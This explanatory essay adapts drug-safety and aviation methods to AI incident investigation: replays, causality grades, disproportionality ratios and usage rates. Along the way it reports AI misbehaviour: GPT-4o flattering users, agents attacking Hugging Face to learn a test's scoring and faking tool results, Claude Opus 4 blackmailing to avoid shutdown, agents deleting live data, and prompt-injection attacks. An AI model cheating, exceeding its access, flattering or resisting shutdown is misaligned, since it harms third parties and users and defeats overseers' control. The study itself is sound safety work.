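Detailed questions don't guarantee agreement either. The Naranjo scale's developers reported kappas of 0.64 to 0.71 on 63 cases, according to LiverTox, but two reviewers who later applied it to 225 suspected liver injuries reached only 0.17. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) compared the WHO-UMC system with a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions. Four experienced raters assessed 48 cases, with two raters using each method on each case. Kappa was 0.61 for the WHO-UMC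 system, whose guidance is deliberately loose, and 0.27 for the flowchart. The sample was small, but the result suggests that anyone designing a scale for AI should test it on independent raters before relying on it.

### A possible scale for AI incidents

The grades below are a proposal that adapts the medical scales, not an existing standard. Each applies to one suspected factor in one incident.

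| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The failure recurs in unaltered replays and is much rarer without the factor, and the difference holds in related cases |
| Probable | The failure is much rarer without the factor, but investigators tested only the original case or couldn't restore it fully |
| Possible | The order of events fits, but nobody has reproduced the failure |
| Unlikely | Investigators reproduced the failure, and it was about as common without the factor |
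| Unassessable | The logs or the model no longer exist |

A record should give the number of runs and failures next to the grade, so that readers can judge what "much rarer" means. Investigators should give no credit for tests that nobody ran. Before grading a factor "unlikely", they should also remove it together with other suspected factors, in case each could have caused the failure by itself.

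Reintroducing the suspected factor matters less here than in medicine. A patient may already be recovering when the doctor stops the drug, but every replay starts from the same point, so alternating runs with and without the factor tests both removal and reintroduction. If the factor is a sentence in the agent's instructions, investigators can also replace it with a harmless sentence of the same length, as a placebo, to check whether any change to the text would have the same effect.

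### The probability of necessity

Replay rates can also answer the but-for question with a number. The probability of necessity, a term from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the chance that a failure which happened with the factor present would not have happened without it. If p1 is the failure rate with the factor and p0 the rate without it, then

probability of necessity = 1 − p0/p1.

The coding agent deletes data in 40 of 100 runs with the error and in 4 of 100 without it, so about 4 of the 40 deletions would probably have happened anyway. The other 36, or 90%, would not have happened without the error (1 − 0.04/0.40 = 0.9).

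This calculation assumes no confounding. Replay largely satisfies this assumption, because the investigator decides which runs contain the error and keeps everything else the same. Confounding is a greater risk in field records, where customers whose agents hit many errors may also have badly organised storage, which could lead to deletions by itself.

It also assumes that the factor never prevents the failure. This would be false if the error sometimes made a careless agent stop and check. The error would then have prevented some of the 4 deletions that happened without it, so fewer than 4 of the 40 deletions with the error would have happened anyway. In that case, 0.9 would be a minimum for the probability of necessity, provided there is still no confounding.

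The estimate is also uncertain because each version was run only 100 times, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.96. It applies to the original deletion only if the replay restored the conditions that mattered.

A factor can have a high probability of necessity but cause few failures. If the failure rate were 40 in a million with the factor and 4 in a million without it, the probability of necessity would still be 0.9.

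### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company looked for the cause in its own training.

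OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The rollback resembles taking a patient off a drug. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible but weaker evidence about which part. OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

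An invented example with two of the changes shows how this can happen.

| Changes in the update | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| User feedback only | 8% |
| Memory only | 7% |
| Both | 30% |

Someone who tested each change separately would see an increase of two or three percentage points and might approve both. Removing either change from the combined update would eliminate most of the problem. The probability of necessity is about 0.77 for the feedback change and 0.73 for the memory change. These add up to more than 1 because many of the flattering answers needed both changes, so they can't be read as shares of the blame.

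OpenAI could test its explanation by training a separate version of the model for each combination of changes. Three changes would require eight versions and ten would require 1,024, so it would have to choose the combinations most likely to have caused the flattery. OpenAI's account doesn't describe such an experiment or give figures for how often the model flattered people before and after the rollback.

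The system prompt was another possible cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt used with the update, and to have found that it differed from the one used after the rollback in ways that could explain the flattery. OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the prompt might account for some of those differences. Running each model with each prompt would separate the two explanations, and would take much less compute than retraining.

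Any of these tests would need a way to measure flattery, which OpenAI's release process lacked. The update's results on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to a rare outside investigation inside an AI company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the six days they spent at OpenAI over three visits. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

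OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions covering 26 June to 13 July, mainly about what the agents did and why. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could say whether a deletion mattered. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

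The investigators' access improved as they found gaps. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected using signs of the intrusion. When the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI then used a simpler search to collect nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93. Anyone who receives selected logs from a company could run the same check.

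About 1,200 agents taking a hacking test were exchanging messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets have this problem. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead, and seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

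Wijk and colleagues conclude that the impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. This is plausible, but nobody could re-run the model most of them used with solvable tasks to see whether it behaved better. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just attacked another company.

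One agent wrote that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. With access to the model, investigators could have tested both reasons in an isolated copy of the environment. They could have given some agents a solvable task and others an impossible one, then shown half of each group a message board where other agents were attacking and the other half a board where they weren't. This would take far fewer resources than re-running the whole incident, which would produce only one result because the 1,200 agents would influence one another.

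At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that agents had faked. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler changes. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was the other model involved in the attack. It made mistakes and often took on the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

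Wijk and colleagues don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents might have followed one another's requests because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, but this was also out of scope. OpenAI's 37-page account covers events from before the attack to the days after it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's account before publication and didn't check its claims.

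A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong post about the report, criticised OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access that air-crash investigators have. The investigators praised OpenAI's openness, but acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access wouldn't have to weigh what they publish against the risk of losing future access.

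### What can prevent or distort a replay

Even with full cooperation, a replay may not match the original incident. Small differences in how servers process requests can change a model's output, even with the same settings and random seed. Repeating the runs deals with most of this problem, but it takes a lot of time and computing power when failures are rare or tasks last for days.

Websites and tools also change, so investigators can save the pages and responses that the agent originally received and play them back. This works until the agent does something new, such as opening a page it never visited the first time. Investigators then need a realistic simulation, or they have to end the run.

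The logs needed to re-run an incident may have been deleted before anyone investigates. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. That works only if someone notices the incident before the initial period ends, which may not happen when the harm is slow or hidden. Keeping all logs indefinitely would solve this problem but put users' private data at risk.

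Model retirement is easier to plan for. In 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and those it uses significantly inside the company. Investigators would also need the software that ran the model and permission to use both the weights and the software. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest supervised access to the same model version and running environment as in the incident, either at the company's offices or through a special interface.

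An agent's written reasoning can suggest what to test, but it may not reflect what caused the agent's behavior. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always "(A)". This made models more likely to answer "(A)" to the next question, but they almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. If an agent writes that it broke a rule because its task was impossible, investigators should make the task possible, re-run the incident, and see whether the agent still breaks the rule.

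Models may also behave differently when they identify a situation as a possible test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), Claude Opus 4 had a chance to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. It did so in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. Part of that gap may have other causes, since the researchers didn't assign runs to these two groups at random. Still, a replay full of obviously fake names could make a dangerous model look safe. Using the original files and messages reduces this risk, and investigators can check the transcripts for signs that the model identified the replay as a possible test.

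### From the trigger to the training

Suppose removing the error from the replay cuts deletions from 40% to 4%. The developer knows what triggered the deletions, but not why the model responds to errors by deleting things. Its training may have rewarded finished tasks without penalising reckless shortcuts. It may have learned from examples in which programmers forced their way past errors, or it may have seen too few examples of stopping to ask. All three explanations would produce the same replay results but call for different changes to training. Preventing this particular error would leave the tendency in place, so another error could trigger it.

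A training ablation tests such explanations directly. The developer trains the same earlier version of the model twice, once with the suspected cause and once without, then puts both resulting models through the same replay. If the model trained without rewards for finished tasks deletes data in 10% of runs instead of 40%, those rewards probably contributed. Training is also partly random, so the developer should repeat it several times each way. An ablation could also test whether training in collaboration made the Hugging Face agents more likely to join in.

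Repeating the full training of a leading model would usually cost too much, so developers can repeat only the last stages or use a smaller model. However, a smaller model may not have the same tendency, and a training ingredient can have different effects at different scales. Removing the ingredient may also make the model worse at its task, which complicates the comparison because a model that rarely reaches the deletion step will delete less data regardless of how it responds to errors.

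Data attribution can narrow the search by estimating which training examples most influenced a particular output. Influence functions, one such method, approximate how the output would have changed if a given example had counted for slightly more or less in training. Researchers at Anthropic applied them in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the coding agent, they might identify forum posts that recommend forcing a deletion after an error. The estimates are rough, and harder to make for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from a fixed set of texts. The developer would still need to retrain the model without those posts and run the replay again to find out whether the posts made a difference.

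## What incident counts can show without usage data

A replay can establish what caused one deletion, but developers and regulators also want to know which kinds of AI system tend to cause harm. They can't replay every incident, and for most incidents nobody outside the company has the logs. They can count the records in a database instead, but if one kind of agent has many more harmful incidents than another, it may be more dangerous, or it may just be more popular or more newsworthy.

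### Why a count is not a rate

The number of records depends on three things:

records = uses × failures per use × share of failures that reach the database.

An agent's recorded deletions could double in a year because it fails twice as often per use, because customers use it twice as much, or because journalists cover twice the share of its failures. Only the first of these is a change in the agent's failure rate.

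Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias. A company's count can be high because it sells many products, or because editors once applied a tag too freely. Low counts are just as hard to interpret, since a country with no records may still have many incidents. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries and spectacular events, and to miss harms that happen inside private organisations or during ordinary administration.

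Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. Drug regulators watch for sudden increases in reports, but the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) lists several innocent explanations for them, including rapid growth in use after a launch, publicity about an unfounded worry, and duplicate reports. All of these could easily affect AI incident counts too.

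*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to separate real changes in risk from changes in attention. Its model estimates the delay between events and reports, which can be months, to reconstruct when the events happened. It also uses Google Trends data to measure public interest. But a serious incident makes people search for it, so the model could misclassify a real increase in harm as an increase in attention.

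*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that an incident database probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm, even if it counts some incidents twice, because so many harms go unreported. A lower bound can help someone decide whether a problem is worth investigating, but it doesn't help to compare two systems, because the true totals could be far higher for both.

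### How selection links unrelated things

Selection can also make two unrelated things look connected. A causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, helps to show how. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an agent's autonomy affects how often its failures harm someone. The diagram has three points:

- **Autonomy.** An arrow may run from here to harm, and the analyst wants to find out whether it does.
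- **Harm.** An arrow runs from here to the database, because victims complain and journalists write about damage.
- **The database.** A further arrow runs here from autonomy, because security researchers test some kinds of system more than others and publish the flaws they find, even if nobody was hurt.

The database in this diagram is what epidemiologists call a collider, because two arrows point to it. An analyst who looks only at recorded events can find an association between autonomy and harm even if neither affects the other.

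In the invented example below, 10% of failures harm someone, whatever the agent's level of autonomy, and 50% of those harmful failures reach the database. Researchers publish 20% of the harmless failures of assistants, which they test a lot, but only 5% of the harmless failures of fully autonomous agents.

| | Assistants | Fully autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful failures | 100 | 100 |
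| Harmful failures in the database | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless failures in the database | 180 | 45 |
| Harmful share of all failures | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful share of the database's records | 22% | 53% |

Publicity can have a similar effect. If journalists cover a failure only when it does serious damage or involves a famous company, every recorded failure at an obscure company will be serious, while many at famous companies will be trivial. Obscure companies would then look more dangerous, even if failures were equally serious everywhere.

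### Autonomy and harm in the Agent Incident Registry

In their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues use 336 AIR records in which a generative AI agent acted. They exclude robots, self-driving cars, and incidents in which a person acted on an AI's output. A real party suffered harm in 81 of these records, or 24%.

This share rises with autonomy, from 8% for both assistants and agents that need approval for consequential actions to 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. EchoLeak counts as an assistant case and the Replit deletion as a semi-autonomous one. The Remoteli bot, which chose and published posts without anyone approving them, was fully autonomous.

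Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding that autonomy makes failures nearly seven times as likely to do harm, because the records reached the public in different ways. In the full catalogue, 179 of 202 attacks in the wild and safety failures involved harm, compared with 5 of 285 vendor disclosures and research demonstrations. Researchers normally design demonstrations to avoid hurting anyone, with exceptions such as one in which code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not consented.

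The table groups the 336 records by how they came to light, using the counts that Kumar and colleagues publish.

| | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm among attacks in the wild and safety failures | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Harm among disclosures and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |
| Harm among all records | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
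| Attacks in the wild and safety failures as a share of all records | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |

The last two rows are almost the same. Nearly all the assistant records come from disclosures and demonstrations, while more than half of the fully autonomous records come from attacks in the wild and safety failures. This difference explains much of the apparent effect of autonomy.

One way to allow for it is direct standardisation, which calculates what each group's share of harm would be if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes. Kumar and colleagues did this for the full catalogue and got 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. These figures no longer show the original steep rise from 8% to 54%, but they are based on a different set of records. For example, the full catalogue includes 44 records on robots,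 self-driving vehicles and similar systems, and 43 of those records involve harm.

The published counts allow the same calculation for the 336 records. For assistants, the harm shares by route are 2 of 3 attacks in the wild, 4 of 4 safety failures, 1 of 57 disclosures and 0 of 19 demonstrations. The 336 records contain 56, 38, 164 and 78 of these respectively, so the standardised share is

(2/3 × 56 + 4/4 × 38 + 1/57 × 164 + 0/19 × 78) ÷ 336 = 23%.

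The other groups come to 28%, 22% and 32%. Kumar and colleagues reasonably give no adjusted estimate for this population because some cells are too small. Only one attack in the wild involved an agent that needed approval. If the coders had labelled that record as harmless, the group's standardised share would have fallen from 28% to 11%.

The adjusted figures also don't show that autonomy is harmless. If a fully autonomous agent's mistakes do more damage, victims will disclose more of them, and coders will classify them as safety failures. Harm would then partly determine the disclosure route, and adjusting for the route would remove some of autonomy's real effect. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the comparison by route as a check on how they found their records, not as a causal adjustment. AIR's records are compatible with autonomy having a large effect or none.

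### When one blog changes the result

AIR also depends heavily on a few publishers. The largest source, a security research blog called Embrace The Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records. None of those 75 involved harm to a real party. The share of records with harm rises from 24% to 31% if that blog is excluded, and to 40% if the ten largest sources are.

These figures show that one productive researcher can move the result by seven percentage points without any change in how agents behave. None of them is the correct figure, because removing one source doesn't make the others representative.

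The usual margin of error doesn't reflect this problem because it's calculated as if each record were independent. Calculated that way, the 95% interval around the 24% runs from 20% to 29%. Kumar and colleagues also resampled whole sources, keeping records from the same website together, and the interval widened to between 15% and 38%. Even this may be too narrow, because records from different websites can come from the same attack campaign or research team. The wider interval also covers only uncertainty within AIR's sample, so it doesn't give a range for how often deployed agents cause harm.

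### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators collect many reports of suspected side effects, but the reports don't show how many people took each drug. Regulators' main statistical method for working around this is disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports compared with its share of other drugs' reports. The first published attempt was Bruno Stricker's 1992 study of reports linking the antibiotic cefaclor to an immune reaction called serum sickness.

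The method could work the same way for AI incidents. Suppose a database holds 500 incidents, 100 of them involving a coding agent called X.

| | Data deletion | Other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | a = 30 | b = 70 |
| All other agents | c = 60 | d = 340 |

Deletions make up 30% of X's incidents but only 15% of the other agents'. The reporting odds ratio compares the two groups using odds:

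reporting odds ratio = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = ad/bc = (30 × 340) ÷ (70 × 60) = 2.43.

A ratio of 1 would mean that deletions were no more prominent among X's incidents than among the others'. The 95% confidence interval, using the formula in *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), is

exp(ln(ad/bc) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)),

which gives a range of 1.46 to 4.04.

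The ratio doesn't require usage data. If X had twice as many users, a and b would both double and the ratio would still be 2.43. X's general fame also cancels out, provided that it raises reports of deletions and of other incidents by the same factor.

Publicity about one type of failure does not cancel out of the ratio. Suppose a widely publicized deletion led journalists to look for more deletions by X, which doubled the reports in cell a. Without that publicity, a would have been 15 and the ratio 1.21, with an interval of 0.65 to 2.26, so publicity alone could account for most of the apparent problem.

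The ratio can also rise because a product has improved. If the developer fixed half of X's other problems, b would fall to 35 and the ratio would double to 4.86, even though X deleted data as often as before. A wave of deletion reports about a rival would increase c and lower the ratio, which could hide a real problem with X.

Analysts need a rule for which ratios to follow up. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common one, which requires a minimum of three or five reports and a confidence interval entirely above 1. Agent X meets both criteria. The EMA considers the choice of thresholds much more important to performance than the choice between the reporting odds ratio and similar statistics. Low thresholds reveal real dangers sooner than high ones but overwhelm investigators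 with false alarms.

Analysts usually screen many combinations of agent and harm, which produces many false alarms. With 50 agents and 20 types of harm, there are 1,000 pairs to check, and around 25 would have intervals entirely above 1 by chance even if no agent had an unusual problem. The rhabdomyolysis study, which looked for drugs linked to severe muscle breakdown, reduced this risk by requiring more than 100 reports per drug and correcting for the number of comparisons. Few AI products have enough recorded incidents to meet a similar minimum.

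### What a signal may claim

A drug that passes the threshold has a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which means only that a database contains more reports of the drug with a particular reaction than expected. A "safety signal" requires evidence, from one or more sources, that suggests a new, possibly causal link and justifies checking it. Neither is a measure of risk, which would require knowing how many people took the drug and how many of them had the reaction.

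The FDA warns that the adverse event reports it collects don't establish that a product caused an event and can't be used to estimate how often events occur. Visitors to its public dashboard must first acknowledge that the data alone can't be used to compare event rates between products, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*.

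The FDA nevertheless acts on signals. Its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains the quarterly list of drugs that the agency is evaluating for possible problems. A drug's appearance on the list does not mean that the FDA has found a causal link. After evaluating the drug, the agency may take no action, change the label, gather more data or, in serious cases, have the drug withdrawn from the market.

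According to reviews of the literature, more than two-thirds of published disproportionality studies over-interpreted their results, for example by claiming causation or calculating how common a reaction was. Over 75% left out details needed to repeat the analysis. In response, 34 experts drew up READUS-PV, a checklist of 32 recommendations published in *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024). Under the checklist, researchers should justify their comparison group and thresholds, report confidence intervals, and make clear that the method alone cannot prove causation or measure incidence. Abstracts should describe the analysis as a way to generate or refine hypotheses.

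In *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024), four of the experts go further and argue that nobody should use these ratios alone to compare drug safety, and that researchers should follow a signal with a case-by-case review. It isn't clear how much the checklist will help. A published reply, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, calls its value in reducing false positives speculative until someone tests it on real analyses.

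Experts also disagree somewhat about whether a larger ratio indicates a larger risk. The EMA cites evidence that the ratios correlate with relative risks from epidemiological studies, where researchers know who took the drug. Fusaroli and colleagues reply that biases can inflate this correlation and that it varies greatly between drugs and reactions. Under either view, the ratio can help decide what to investigate first. The method is probably most useful for serious reactions that are rare but often due to a drug when they occur, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms, because clinical trials are usually too small to reveal them.

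### Could it work for AI incidents?

Nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of an AI incident database. When Sidhu and colleagues review ways to analyse many incidents together, they discuss recurring harms and forecasting but not this method.

AIR shows what could go wrong when fully autonomous agents are treated as the drug and realised harm as the side effect. Of its 336 records, 59 concern fully autonomous agents, and 32 of those involve harm, compared with 49 of the other 277. The odds ratio is 5.5, with an interval of about 3 to 10, which would easily pass the usual threshold. When only attacks in the wild and safety failures are counted, the ratio falls to 2.7 and the interval widens to between 0.7 and 10.3. Only three of the remaining records involve harm, too few for a useful comparison.

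Splitting the records this way resembles the subgroup analysis that the EMA recommends considering. Subgroup analysis has improved signal detection in large international drug databases, typically when analysts divide reports by patients' age or region. The EMA cautions that small databases may not benefit, and AIR, with 487 records, is very small by the standards of drug databases.

The closest published work on AI may be *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), a framework for using individual reports to find groups that a system harms more than others. It accounts for uneven reporting by assuming a limit on how much a group's reporting rate differs from the average. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a system's users but 40% of the people reporting harm, twice its share of users. If the group's harms are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to be reported, its members'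 risk of harm is at least 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times the average.

The same reasoning would help with agent X. An analyst who was confident that publicity had at most doubled the deletion reports could conclude that the undistorted ratio was at least 1.21, before allowing for chance. That limit would be hard to justify, since nobody can count the deletions that went unreported. The framework also requires the group's share of all users, which AI incident databases don't hold.

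For now, editors could sensibly use the method to rank combinations for review. An editor could read the 30 reports on agent X, check them for duplicates, find out how each became public and look for a common sequence of events. If the pattern remained after these checks, the developer could try to reproduce it.

### What selected records can support

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, even without a representative sample. If the founder's account of the PocketOS deletion is right, a coding agent can find a credential meant for another purpose and use it to destroy live data. That is true however rare such deletions are, and a company can reasonably respond by limiting what its credentials allow.

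Records can also suggest hypotheses. If an analyst notices several cases in which an agent encountered an error and then tried a more powerful command, that is a good reason to test whether errors trigger that behavior. The pattern might be a coincidence or a result of what journalists find interesting, but the test will not depend on how the analyst got the idea.

A third use is finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack behind EchoLeak. The benchmark pairs each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with each of 62 attacks, giving 1,054 cases. In each case, the tool's output contains an attacker's instruction.

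Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with AIR's 12 categories of system or component through which an incident can happen, such as browser agents and memory stores. InjecAgent runs its tests in a generic setup, so the researchers matched each tool to the kind of deployed agent that would normally use it. The cases covered only three of the 12 categories, with 434 cases for enterprise assistants, 434 for browser agents and 186 for coding agents.

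All 1,054 InjecAgent test cases involve an attacker. AIR holds 92 safety failures in which no attacker supplied the trigger, and 87 of them harmed a real party. In 82 of the 92, the agent itself acted. Some of these agents ran destructive commands or published material that nobody had asked them to publish. An agent that passes every InjecAgent test could therefore still delete a customer's database after an ordinary error.

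InjecAgent's designers built it to test hidden instructions, so a developer who relied on it alone could miss failures that happen without an attacker. Other well-known benchmarks don't necessarily fill this gap. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, but its 629 security cases also use attackers, and AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. To cover failures without an attacker, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and its chances to recover from mistakes. For the coding agent, a tester might make a clean-up command fail halfway through, with live data in a neighbouring folder, and see what the agent does next.

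The audit holds up despite AIR's selection bias because a handful of real failures without an attacker would be enough to reveal the gap. The number 92 adds little, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using record counts to set priorities for benchmarks. Failures without an attacker make up 19% of AIR's records, but they could account for a far larger or smaller share of the harm agents do. AIR also can't show that a set of tests is complete, because a kind of failure that nobody has disclosed would be missing from AIR and might be missing from the tests too.

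## Adding usage data and comparison groups

Incident counts lack a measure of use and a comparison group that differs in the property being studied but is otherwise similar. Aviation, medicine and automated driving have all found ways to supply part of this missing information.

### Choosing what to divide by

Developers can measure an agent's use in sessions, tasks or tool calls (single actions, such as running a command). The choice of unit can reverse a comparison, as these invented figures show.

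| | Agent for long jobs | Agent for short jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Tasks | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Tool calls | 4,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Deletions of live data | 60 | 45 |
| Deletions per 10,000 sessions | 6 | 4.5 |
| Deletions per 10,000 tasks | 6 | 1.5 |
| Deletions per million tool calls | 15 | 30 |

The first agent deletes data four times as often as the second per task, but half as often per tool call. Both figures are right, but a customer with a job to hand over needs the rate per task for similar jobs. An engineer who wants to know how often a single command goes wrong needs the rate per tool call, and should probably count only calls that could have deleted something.

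Someone measuring the effect of a property shouldn't divide by anything the property changes. If an agent that continues after errors makes twice as many tool calls and deletes twice as much customer data per task, its deletion rate per call will look normal.

Failures and usage also have to be counted in matching units. The robotaxi company Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, which is one crash in 200 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then hits another car has one crash in 100 miles, so it looks twice as dangerous, though every driver had one crash per 100 miles. Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes makes the comparison fair. For every million miles driven in the US in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Teams of AI agents raise the same problem. The Hugging Face break-in, for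 example, was one incident but involved about 700 agents.

### How aviation joined reports to flights

In 2007 the FAA and seven airlines set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to pool safety data that airlines had kept to themselves. ASIAS says more than 220 operators have now signed up. The FAA (2020) told Congress that by March 2020 ASIAS had access to over 31 million digital flight records and 500,000 safety reports from pilots, controllers and others.

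For each flight, analysts assemble radar data into one continuous track from departure to arrival, then attach the airline's recorded flight data, any reports from the pilots or controllers, and the weather. An analyst who reads a pilot's account of a bad approach can then check what the aircraft did and look for other flights that did the same but went unreported. Airlines agreed to let their data be joined this way only in 2015, eight years after the programme began. A 2021 study of faults in the radio signals that guide aircraft to a runway was possible only with the joined data.

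Airlines would not share sensitive data until they had agreed on how to protect it. The non-profit MITRE acts as a trusted third party. It encrypts and removes details that identify a flight, such as the aircraft's tail number, before joining the records. Participants may not use the data to punish anyone, and a board of FAA and industry representatives authorises each study. This confidentiality also limits who can use the results. In 2021 the FAA still did not give its own safety inspectors access to the national trends.

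Europe's equivalent, Data4Safety, has similar rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) leads it, and members can join or leave freely. According to EASA's *2024* (2024), a contractor holds the safety reports, flight data, air traffic data and weather data, and a panel of members supervises it. The first in-depth studies covered wrongly set altimeters and poor take-off performance. Kinders (2025) writes in *Introduction to Data4Safety (D4S)* that nobody may use the programme for targeted oversight of a particular organisation or person, and that it applies a "rule of three", which in data sharing usually means publishing a result only if at least three organisations contributed to it. The founding airlines and the first group to join them operated about 1,935 aircraft, or 29% of the commercial fleet in EASA's member states. Because these airlines volunteered, results from their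 data may not hold for the rest of the fleet.

### What the Washington collision revealed

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board compared what people had reported before the accident with what instruments had recorded. The figures in the table come from testimony by the board's chairwoman, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

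| Source | What it counted near the airport | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports, one programme | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 1.5 |
| Ground receivers | Orders to climb or descend from collision-avoidance systems | 15 |
| Automated risk detection | Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| Radar analysis | Helicopter on either of two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 |

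The periods differ, and many of the 390 encounters were probably not dangerous. But someone who relied on the pilots' reports would have had little idea how often the two kinds of aircraft came near each other.

ASIAS had access to the data behind the 390 encounters but did not actively monitor it. There was also no standard definition of "too close", so it was hard to compare airports or follow a trend. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) notes that ASIAS's first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the automated system also sent FAA reviewers 874 reports about the area. The reviewers looked mostly for broken rules and classed none of the reports as a near midair collision.

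Similarly, an AI developer with complete logs can miss a pattern unless someone defines the event in advance, for example as "a command that would have deleted live data if it had succeeded", and counts it routinely. The Board recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of them. It also wants the FAA to promptly tell everyone involved in these encounters. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that they had been triggering alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

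### Adding a population to drug reports

Drug regulators had plenty of reports but, as with AI incidents, no count of users. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could supply one. That system, Sentinel, uses the electronic records of insurers and health systems, which show who received a drug and what happened to them next. The records stay with each organisation, which converts its data to a common format, runs a program sent by the FDA's team, and returns summary results.

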